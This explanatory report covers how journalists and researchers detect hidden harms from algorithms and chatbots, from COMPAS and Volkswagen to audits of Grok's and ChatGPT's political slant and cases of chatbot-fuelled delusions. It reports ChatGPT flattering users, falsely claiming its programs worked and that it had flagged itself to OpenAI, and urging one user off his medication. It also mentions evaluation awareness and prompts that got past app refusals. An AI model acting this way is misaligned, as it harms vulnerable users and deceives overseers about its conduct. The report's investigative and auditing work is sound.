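The Nigerian researchers could test tablets without examining the patients who took them. Outsiders can likewise test a chatbot's answers without finding anyone who read them. They can ask two versions of a chatbot about the fuel tax many times and count how many of each version's answers favour the tax. Reporters have repeatedly questioned Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for a similar purpose.

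By the same formula, detecting a change from 50 to 60 percent in how often the chatbot favours the tax takes about 385 replies per version. One person with a script could collect those replies in an afternoon, while surveying 19,600 people is a major project.

Part of the saving comes from looking for a bigger difference. Detecting a two-point change in the answers would also require about 9,800 replies per version, though replies cost far less than interviews. But the answers are likely to change more than opinions do. Suppose 20 million of the 100 million users ask about the tax, and the altered version gives a tenth of them a favourable answer they would not otherwise have received. If one in ten of those two million people changes sides, the tax gains 200,000 supporters, a shift of 0.2 points among all users. Detecting that shift would take about 980,000 people per group. The 385 replies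 would be enough to detect the change in the chatbot, but not to determine how many people, if any, it had won over.

The difference between none and 200,000 matters because slanted answers do not always change minds, as Naveed and Fain found with their flattering chatbots. The count also does not show that the new version is worse. If good evidence for the tax appeared between the two versions, a chatbot that favoured it more often might be better informed.

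An auditor also has to vary the wording of the prompt, since 385 replies to one wording show only how the chatbot responds to that wording. Someone must then decide which replies favour the tax, even though many will list points on both sides.

### What makes a story reportable

An editor who received either result would still have to decide whether it was news. In 1965, Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge published an influential list of the qualities that make events newsworthy, as part of a study of foreign news in the Norwegian press. Harcup and O'Neill tested that list on three British newspapers in *What Is News?* (2001) and proposed their own. In *What is news?* (2016), they applied their list to 711 leading stories from ten British papers. Bad news appeared in 442 of the stories and surprise in 345. Magnitude, which covers large numbers of people and large potential consequences, appeared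 in 165.

Harcup and O'Neill concluded that a story generally needs at least one quality from their revised list, and preferably several. The fuel-tax shift has magnitude and involves a powerful company, which also counts. But it has no striking pictures, accident, rescue or court case to provide drama. It isn't clearly bad news either, because readers who favour the tax may be pleased.

A test of the chatbot's answers makes a better news story than a small shift in opinion. The revised list of news values includes exclusivity, which covers stories that a news organisation generates through its own investigations, surveys or polls. A newspaper that runs the 385 queries has a story that no rival has, and it can print the answers.

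These counts describe stories that newspapers published. They can't show how many statistical stories editors turned down, or why.

Psychologists have offered another reason why a story might need a named person. For *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), researchers paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars each to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. People who saw a picture and short description of one girl gave an average of $2.83, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Psychologists call this preference for a specific person the identifiable-victim effect. When the researchers told people beforehand that individuals attract more sympathy than statistics, gifts to the girl fell to $1.36 and gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed.

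The evidence for the effect has since weakened considerably. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, pointed out that the two appeals differed in several other ways. The girl's appeal had a photograph, a story and an explanation of how the money would help her, while the statistical appeal had only bullet points. In two experiments with 924 and 1,085 participants, they found no significant difference between appeals about one person and appeals about many. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the original study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found no support for the effect.

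Statistics may work better than individual stories when the aim is to change policy. Hart and colleagues describe earlier research in which Americans supported welfare programmes more after reading about poverty in general than after reading about one poor person. They also cite evidence that reading about a single victim can lead people to blame that person for the problem. Readers of a story about one user misled by a chatbot might likewise conclude that she was gullible.

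So reporters probably can't justify ignoring statistical harms by saying that readers care only about individuals. A more practical reason to want a case is that reporters can interview a named person and check her account against her chat history, whereas with a two-point shift in opinion they can check only somebody's calculation.

### When someone supplies the number

Newspapers do report harms without identifiable victims when a credible source has done that calculation. COMEAP, the expert committee that advises the British government on air pollution, estimated in *The Mortality Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Air Pollution* (2010) that man-made particles had an effect in 2008 "equivalent to nearly 29,000 deaths". Several newspapers later ran the figure, and Full Fact's *The 29,000 air pollution deaths that aren't quite what they seem* notes that it reached the front page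 of *Metro*. This coverage came just after Public Health England, a government agency, had used the 2010 national estimate to calculate figures for local areas.

The 29,000 are as hard to identify as the two million supporters of the fuel tax. COMEAP explained that pollution acts together with other causes of death and that its estimate cannot be applied to individuals. Pollution may have contributed to the earlier deaths of as many as 200,000 people, who lost an average of about two years of life each, though the committee called this speculative. Newspapers printed the 29,000 figure despite the committee's warning that the true effect could be anywhere from a sixth of its estimates to double them.

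Air pollution has advantages as a news story. Readers agree that an early death is bad, but they disagree about fuel tax. The committee also had good data. It combined air pollution levels and the number of deaths with an estimate, from a large American study, of how much pollution raises death rates.

An outsider could attempt a similar calculation for a chatbot. Repeated queries would show how far its answers lean, and an experiment could estimate how many people such answers persuade. The outsider would also need the number of users who asked about the fuel tax, which is in the company's logs.

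## How outsiders found earlier hidden harms in algorithms

Before outsiders began to test chatbots, they had found hidden harms in other products, usually without seeing the company's logs. Their evidence came from court records, advertising accounts, paid volunteers and, in one case, measurements of vehicle exhaust. The people affected had seldom complained. A defendant doesn't see how software scored other defendants, and a woman looking for a flat doesn't see the advertisements a landlord has kept from her.

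### Court records and a secret risk score

Many American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. One widely used program, COMPAS, scores each defendant from 1 to 10. In "Machine Bias" (2016), the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica investigated whether COMPAS treated black and white defendants equally. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, told ProPublica that the formula included factors such as education and employment, but kept the exact calculation secret.

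The reporters didn't need the formula because they could get the scores under Florida's open-records law. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained two years of scores from the Broward County sheriff, covering 18,610 people, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched names and birth dates to public criminal records, then checked who had a new arrest within two years. In a random sample of 400, about 4 percent of the matches were wrong.

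Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48 percent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 percent of black defendants.

Northpointe replied that the reporters had chosen the wrong measure. Among defendants COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could read a high score in much the same way for either group. The company also listed technical mistakes. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica concedes one, which affected four of 10,985 defendants and did not change the result.

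### Why both sets of figures were correct

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the two kinds of fairness conflict whenever one group reoffends more often than the other. Her proof uses this equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the software rates high risk, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low risk. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but a different p, their FPRs must differ, unless the software never rates a non-reoffender high risk.

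In the Broward data, about 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had worked equally well for both groups, with the positive predictive value of 63 percent and false negative rate of 28 percent that it had for black defendants, the equation would give a false positive rate of 45 percent for black defendants and 27 percent for white defendants. The rate is lower for white defendants because proportionally fewer of them reoffend, so the software flags fewer of them and raises fewer false alarms, which are spread over more non-reoffenders.

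The proof doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. Someone still has to decide which errors matter most, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. If a high score brings a harsher penalty, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants will receive that penalty more often than white defendants. The records also count arrests rather than crimes, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct.

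Two months after the article, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could still consult COMPAS, but only with a written warning that studies had raised questions about how the software classified minority offenders.

Anyone who tests a chatbot for political slant will probably face an objection like Northpointe's, because a chatbot that praises both parties equally may fail a test of whether its answers follow the evidence.

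### Buying an advertisement

Facebook had no duty to hand over records, so ProPublica investigated by buying advertisements. In October 2016, its reporters bought one in the housing category and used Facebook's menu to exclude people whom the company had classified as having an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "affinity". Facebook approved it within fifteen minutes, although American law has banned racial discrimination in housing advertisements since 1968. The company promised better checks, but a year later the reporters bought dozens of rental advertisements that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews and Spanish speakers, and Facebook approved them all within minutes.

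The law forbade the advertisement itself, so the reporters did not have to find a tenant who had missed out on a flat. By buying ads, the reporters showed that landlords could discriminate on Facebook, but not how many did.

The National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, ran similar tests with an invented property company and sued Facebook in 2018. In March 2019, Facebook settled with the alliance and several other groups. It agreed to pay just under $5 million and to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode.

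### Paying people to share their feeds

Outsiders had to look at people's screens to learn what Facebook was showing them. In 2020, The Markup, another nonprofit newsroom, began paying a panel of Americans to install Citizen Browser, an application that copied what appeared when they logged in to Facebook. Software removed personal details before the reporters saw the data. Panellists had also reported their age, race, gender and politics, so The Markup could compare different groups' feeds.

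Before the 2020 election, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that the company had stopped recommending political groups. In January 2021, The Markup reported that its panel was still seeing these recommendations. Facebook blamed technical problems and soon said it would permanently stop recommending political groups. A few months later, the panel's data showed that companies had targeted credit advertisements by age, despite the 2019 settlement.

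A panellist had no reason to think a suggestion to join a political group was odd, and the reporters recognised a broken promise only because they knew what Facebook had told the Senate. Their method had gaps because Citizen Browser worked on computers, while many people use Facebook on their phones, and because people who accept payment to share their feeds may differ from those who refuse. It also depended on Facebook tolerating it to some degree, and Facebook later disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting advertisements through volunteers' browsers.

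### Cars that behaved differently under test

Like users of a flattering chatbot, owners of Volkswagen's diesel cars were pleased with the product. The cars were economical and drove well, and their pollution went into air that everybody shared.

In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. The group hoped to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. The engineers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them in cities, on motorways and in the hills. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed the standard laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

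The road tests did not show what caused the difference. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. Regulators kept testing and refused to approve the next year's models. In September 2015, the company admitted that its software detected the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion in the United States.

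People who test AI models have a similar worry, that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They call this evaluation awareness.

In other ways the engineers had an easier job than chatbot auditors do. Every Jetta of that type ran the same software, so they could learn a great deal about the others by testing one. The law also limited emissions in grams per mile, which their instruments could measure. Chatbot auditors have no legal limit for flattery and no instrument for measuring it that everyone accepts.

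### Whether naming a company changes its product

Volkswagen stopped because regulators could keep its cars off the market. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined whether publicity could change a product without that threat. An earlier audit, *Gender Shades*, had tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and had publicly named the companies that made it: Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The audit used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The software made most of its mistakes on women with darker skin.

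Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again in August 2018, about fifteen months after the first one. They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that *Gender Shades* had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
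| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved most on the group that had the worst results in the first audit. In 2018, both unnamed companies made more errors on that group than any of the named ones.

This evidence is encouraging, but the sample is only five companies, and they were not assigned at random. No one had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved from a worse start. A company that knows which photographs an auditor will use can improve its results on those photographs without doing as well on other faces.

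The named companies also had good reason to fix the fault, because customers want software that classifies faces correctly. Naveed and Fain's participants, however, found the most accurate chatbot the least satisfying. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering after an audit may please its users less, so publicity could have a weaker effect on it.

### Asking Grok the same questions again

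Chatbots don't leave public records, so newsrooms have to question them directly. *The New York Times* did this in 2025 for *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's application programming interface (API), which lets software query the model.

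The reporters wanted to know how Grok would have answered in earlier months. xAI had begun publishing Grok's standing instructions, or system prompt, after an employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok repeated to the public. The reporters could therefore load the instructions from a given date and ask the questions again.

They asked, for example, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May instructions, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" on the subject. Under the 6 July instructions, which included being "politically incorrect", Grok answered that data suggested more violent incidents on the left. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) gives another example. Musk objected when Grok named misinformation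 and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and promised to fix the answer by morning. Grok then named low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's.

FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reproduces the overall finding that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

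Those totals are weaker evidence of a deliberate push than they may seem. Suppose 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If each answer were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four. The individual answers are more convincing, because some of them changed in the direction Musk had publicly demanded. The reporters also questioned a version xAI sold to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, The Decoder reports, so the instructions probably caused the slant.

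The reporters could trace the cause only because xAI had made its instructions public. If the company had changed the model's weights instead, they would have needed the old model as well as the old instructions. A newsroom can avoid that problem by saving answers regularly. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a team that put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign and found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time.

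### Forced choices before the 2026 midterms

Shortly before the November 2026 US midterm elections, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the researchers used the API and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97 percent. The two models named the same candidate in fewer than a tenth of the races.

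When the researchers put the same question to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok, both declined to pick anyone. OpenAI argued that the test therefore did not reflect people's experience of ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the refusals and that the candidates the apps then named largely matched his earlier results. He also expected the same leanings to affect more general conversations about which issues matter. That is plausible, but the forced choices don't test it. When a model must name someone, even a slight preference can decide its answer in every race.

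UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that the technology site TechCrunch asked Parikh to repeat 30 of the races with web search switched off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, the Republican in one, and declined in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference came mostly from its weights, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and where. With search on, 39 percent of Grok's answers had cited a Christian conservative voter guide.

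Thirty races is a small sample, but the contrast is large enough to take seriously. The researchers could not fully explain it. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that each request to Grok's API included about 1,240 extra tokens (fragments of text that a model processes) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. These tokens may have contained further instructions.

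Testers can judge a chatbot more reliably when a question has a right answer. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which put voters' questions to seven chatbots and search tools. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about how and when to vote were inaccurate or out of date, including about a third of Claude's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude told a Michigan voter that the registration deadlines were later than they were.

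Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that testing partly through the API may have left out some of its safeguards. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and website answers and found them similar. In Convovo's test, the apps had refused a question that the API answered, so auditors need to make this comparison for each kind of question.

### Answers inside users' own accounts

Two Jettas with the same software behave alike, but two ChatGPT accounts may answer differently because ChatGPT can remember what each user has told it and use that in its answers. An API request doesn't include that history.

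Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) got around this with a panel, much as The Markup had, in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that put the same political questions to ChatGPT through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI models then rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), without being told whether ChatGPT had personalised it.

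Asking everything twice let the researchers measure how much two answers varied with memory off, and so whether memory made a difference. Answers with and without memory differed by only about 0.1 points more on the seven-point scale than two answers without memory did. On average, memory also moved answers slightly towards the participant's own party. The sources and tone hardly differed, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

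A user who sees a single answer cannot notice a difference of a tenth of a point. One of the judges came from OpenAI, but this is less worrying than it may appear. A judge that favoured one party would presumably do so for answers with and without memory alike, so most of its bias would cancel out in the comparison. The results are still preliminary.

The researchers repeated the test with 167 users a week after the vote, this time asking ChatGPT whom the users should have voted for. Princeton CITP's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576 before the election. Memory made no difference, since 17 of the 34 answers came with it on and 17 with it off. ChatGPT had also stopped citing Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built in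 for the election. That source had appeared in 78 percent of its earlier answers to voting-advice questions. The researchers cannot tell whether ChatGPT was reacting to the end of the election or to the past tense of the question.

Such rare answers are easy to miss. If each answer were independent, a reporter who asked ten of these questions would have a 57 percent chance of seeing no recommendation at the rate after the election. At the rate before the election, she would have to ask about 200 to have an even chance of seeing one.

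The Princeton extension also differed from Citizen Browser in what it recorded. The Markup used Citizen Browser to copy what Facebook chose to put in people's feeds. ChatGPT mostly responds to questions, and the Princeton researchers wrote the questions themselves. Their results show how ChatGPT would answer on the participants' accounts, but not how many participants would ever have asked. Copying people's real conversations would show that, but it would intrude more on their privacy, because a chat history contains what the user wrote as well as what the company displayed.

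OpenAI has such conversations. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* quotes the company as saying that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show any detectable political bias, a figure based partly on real use. That may be compatible with the Princeton results, because most people ask ChatGPT about other things and the company may use a stricter definition of bias. Outsiders can't check the figure without a sample of the same conversations.

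The reporters who examined COMPAS could compare each defendant's score with later arrests because the county kept arrest records. Nobody, including OpenAI, has a similar record of how people voted after asking ChatGPT for advice, because ballots are secret.

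## Press investigations of delusions and companion apps

Relatives, doctors and the police notice when a chatbot user has a breakdown or dies, whereas nobody can match a secret ballot to a chat history. Since 2023, reporters have used these breakdowns and deaths to investigate chatbots that encouraged false beliefs or became a user's closest companion. Unlike the newsrooms that questioned Grok, they have often been able to read the users' conversations.

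### Companion apps in 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man it called Pierre, who had despaired about climate change. His widow told the paper about his conversations with "Eliza", a character on the app Chai. According to the podcast *The Jordan Harbinger Show*, Pierre came to believe after six weeks of intense conversation that his family was dead and that his suicide would save the planet. Chai's makers said they had added a crisis warning. Reporters at *Vice* then tried the app and still got harmful answers about suicide.

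Reporters learned about people's experiences with Replika, a companion app, from what users wrote in public. Early in 2023, *Vice* quoted app-store reviews from people who said their companion had made unwanted sexual advances. In February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and the company removed erotic role play. Users then filled a Reddit forum with messages of grief, and the press wrote about how attached they had been. Before the change, contented users had little reason to tell anyone about that attachment.

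Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to an invented character on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October, and *The New York Times* reported his story at the same time. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her case to go ahead. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

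### Emails that ChatGPT told people to send

Kashmir Hill, a reporter at *The New York Times*, learned of the problem when strangers began emailing her in March 2025 about great discoveries they had made with ChatGPT. In an interview for The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025), she recalls that the discoveries varied but the senders all said ChatGPT had told them to contact her. It had given them lists of reporters that included her name. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* notes that ChatGPT described her as "empathetic" and "grounded". Hill had received strange emails for decades and at first assumed that these senders were mentally unwell, but when she replied, many of them struck her as stable.

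The people she wrote about included Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a reprint of Hill's article, reports that he had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before asking it about the theory that we live in a computer simulation. According to an extract on Longreads, ChatGPT then told him that the world had been built to contain him, and that he should give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and see as little of other people as possible. He did so, and spent a week trying to escape from what he believed was a false universe.

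When Torres eventually confronted ChatGPT, it replied that it had manipulated him. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* reports that it also claimed to have done the same to 12 other people. It then told him to alert OpenAI and the press. ChatGPT had no way to get information about 12 other victims, so its confession was no more reliable than its earlier claims about the simulation. When Hill's article appeared in June 2025, Torres was still talking to ChatGPT and believed it was sentient.

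These emails are an exception to the rule that satisfied users don't come forward. Many of the senders were delighted with ChatGPT and wrote to announce a discovery. Hill recognised a possible harm because she could compare dozens of messages, while each sender knew only about his own. But this works only for beliefs that people want to publicise, and someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to distrust her sister has no such reason to write to a newspaper.

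### Three weeks of Allan Brooks's conversations

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, supplied much fuller evidence by sending *New York Times* reporters his whole ChatGPT history. The paper had contacted him after he posted a comment on Reddit about his experience. DT Next reprinted the reporters' August 2025 article as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

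In May, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi after watching a video with his 8-year-old son. Over the next 21 days, he spent about 300 hours in conversation with it, or some 14 hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

Brooks remarked early on that physicists seemed to be taking a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, saw this as the point where the replies changed from fairly accurate to flattering. ChatGPT was soon calling his vague ideas about numbers and time "revolutionary".

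Brooks, who had not finished high school, was sceptical. Eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

He also wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs that were supposed to use his formula to break the encryption that protects payments. When the programs made little headway, ChatGPT falsely told him they had worked. It then told him he had to warn the authorities, and he wrote to computer security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Almost nobody replied. ChatGPT said the silence was a sign of how serious his findings were, and that a security agency was probably watching him. The reporters showed the mathematics to Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at the University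 of California, Los Angeles, who was not persuaded by the formulas or the programs.

Brooks finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true at close to zero. He went back to ChatGPT, and after a long argument it said that the work was not real.

Brooks had checked the chatbot's claims far more often than most people would, but nearly always by asking the chatbot itself. Gemini had not been part of that conversation and received the whole story in a single message.

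To test how much this mattered, the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the transcript and asked each model for the next reply. Both went along with the delusion, much as ChatGPT had. An auditor who only described Brooks's theory to Gemini in a new chat might have missed this and concluded that it handled delusions well. The test doesn't show that either model would have led Brooks from a conversation about pi to a belief in a global emergency, because both were continuing a story that ChatGPT had already built up.

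Even the full transcript did not settle what had happened to Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, read hundreds of pages and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble, and the therapist he began seeing in July did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. The reporters read hundreds of the transcript's more than 3,000 pages and used AI systems to search the rest by theme and summarise each day, so they could have missed an influence they had not thought to search for.

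### A former OpenAI researcher reads the same transcript

*The New York Times* disclosed in the article that it was suing OpenAI over copyright, so it helps that someone outside the newspaper examined the same conversations. Brooks let Steven Adler read the chats in full. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety, and had publicly warned about the speed of AI development when he left. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes what Adler found.

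After the delusion collapsed, Brooks had demanded that ChatGPT report itself. It told him it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that OpenAI's staff would review the conversation. ChatGPT could not do this. Adler knew how the system worked, but the claims were so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the feature since he left.

Brooks had also complained to OpenAI himself, in detail. Most of the replies were generic, and some explained how to change his personalisation settings. One support agent eventually acknowledged a critical failure in the company's safeguards. A dissatisfied user's complaint can therefore fail to reach anyone who understands it, and a user who believes the chatbot has already reported the problem may never complain.

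Adler then ran the transcript through automated classifiers, programs that label each message. OpenAI had developed and published them with MIT researchers. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers labeled more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent as affirming that he was special.

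These percentages would be more informative alongside the same measurements for ordinary conversations. If the classifiers also found unwavering agreement in 80 percent of chats about recipes, that result would hardly distinguish Brooks's conversation from the others. The exercise does show that software can flag a conversation before the user complains, provided that someone with access to the logs runs it and knows the normal rates.

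### Chats that users had made public

*The Wall Street Journal* found a way to read the ChatGPT conversations of people who had not contacted anyone. When a user shares a chat, ChatGPT creates a web page for it, and search engines had listed many of these pages. According to the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the newspaper's work, *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, reporter Sam Schechner heard about the pages and asked data reporter Sam Kessler to help him collect them.

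According to the *Journal*'s account of its method, quoted on Slashdot, its reporters analysed 96,000 transcripts that users had shared between May 2023 and August 2025, and reviewed more than 100 unusually long ones. Dozens of those had delusional features, such as long exchanges in which ChatGPT endorsed mystical or pseudoscientific ideas.

People had chosen to share the chats in this collection, perhaps because they were proud of them, and the reporters concentrated on the longest. The collection was therefore not a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, although Landymore calls it a "random assortment" in *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis*. If "dozens" means 50, that is about one in 2,000 of the shared transcripts. The true share could be higher, since the reporters did not read most of the shorter ones, and neither figure would give the rate among all users.

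The search did have an advantage over the other press investigations, because it could find people who were still happy with what ChatGPT had told them. The reporters needed only a transcript that looked strange, not a complaint. They could not always tell whether the user believed what was in it or was writing fiction. A conversation in which ChatGPT gradually turned someone against her sister would probably have looked like ordinary advice.

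At about the same time, OpenAI removed the option that let search engines list shared chats, after reports that users had exposed private information by mistake. The change protected users but made the *Journal*'s search hard to repeat.

### Tips, relatives and court papers

The *Journal* had published its first detailed case in July 2025. Julie Jargon profiled Jacob Irwin, a young autistic man who believed, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a major scientific breakthrough, and who was later hospitalized with psychosis. His mother went through his chat history and asked ChatGPT what had gone wrong, and it replied with a confession, as it had to Torres.

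Jargon's next case came from a resident of Greenwich, Connecticut, who told her about Stein-Erik Soelberg, a local man who had killed his mother and then himself. Jargon and Kessler found that he had posted dozens of hours of material on social media about his conversations with ChatGPT, which he called "Bobby". The posts were public and showed he was in trouble, but no reporter had come across them before the killing. That story led to another tip, about Jonathan Gavalas, who had fallen in love with a persona of Google's Gemini and died by suicide.

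Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents learned about his conversations with ChatGPT only afterward. Hill told The Verge that Raine's father had searched his son's phone for an explanation, expecting to find it in text messages or social media, and found months of these conversations. ChatGPT had given Raine crisis lines to call, but it had also given him information about methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, on the day Hill's article appeared. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times.

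Google has made a similar defense in a lawsuit over Gavalas's death. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* reports that the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Gemini had referred him to a crisis line several times. The judge had not ruled when the article appeared. Because lawyers quote the most damaging passages in a complaint and the company quotes the most helpful ones in its reply, reporters who have only the court papers can't see the rest of the conversation. Brooks and Irwin also sued OpenAI, in November 2025, but reporters had already seen their chats and did not have to depend on the lawyers' extracts.

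By 2026, cases were reaching the press by many routes. Micky Small, a writer, gave CBS News hundreds of pages of chat logs in which ChatGPT told her that she was at least 12,000 years old. In OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), she insists that she had not asked it to play a role and had repeatedly asked whether its claims were real. After Austin Gordon died by suicide, his former partner told Gordon's story to 404 Media's *Tell Everyone*. MPR News (2026) reports that Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter had died by suicide, decided against a lawsuit and went public herself.

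Journalists also learned of cases from prosecutors. Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* describes a man who claimed that ChatGPT encouraged him to keep broadcasting his views while he was stalking women. This evidence is weaker than a transcript because some of it is only the defendant's account of what ChatGPT told him.

### What the companies changed

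Companies often changed their products soon after these stories appeared. The timing alone is weak evidence that the stories caused the changes, because lawsuits, official inquiries and the companies' own research were under way at the same time.

| Date | Change | What came shortly before | Other likely reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew an extremely flattering update to ChatGPT | Complaints from users | Its own review of the update |
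| August 2025 | OpenAI promised to detect distress better and to remind users to take breaks | Articles about Torres and Irwin; reporters' work on Brooks | Work with mental health experts |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls | The article about Raine | His parents' lawsuit; a federal inquiry |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s | A year of coverage of Setzer | Several lawsuits; pressure from lawmakers |
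| Early 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model behind many of the 2025 cases | More reports of delusions and deaths | Lawsuits; newer models |

Investigative reporting had little to do with the first change. Users could see that the April update was absurdly flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within days. Brooks talked to the restored version in May, and its flattery was evidently mild enough for most people to accept.

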